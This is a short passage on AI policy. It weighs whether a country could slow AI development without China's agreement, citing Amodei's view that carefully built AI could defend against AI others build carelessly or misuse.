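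A longer slowdown would need either China's agreement or a strong defence. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, such AI could provide a defensive advantage of the kind Assadi describes. But a country that slowed down for years while its rival didn't would be defending itself with weaker AI.
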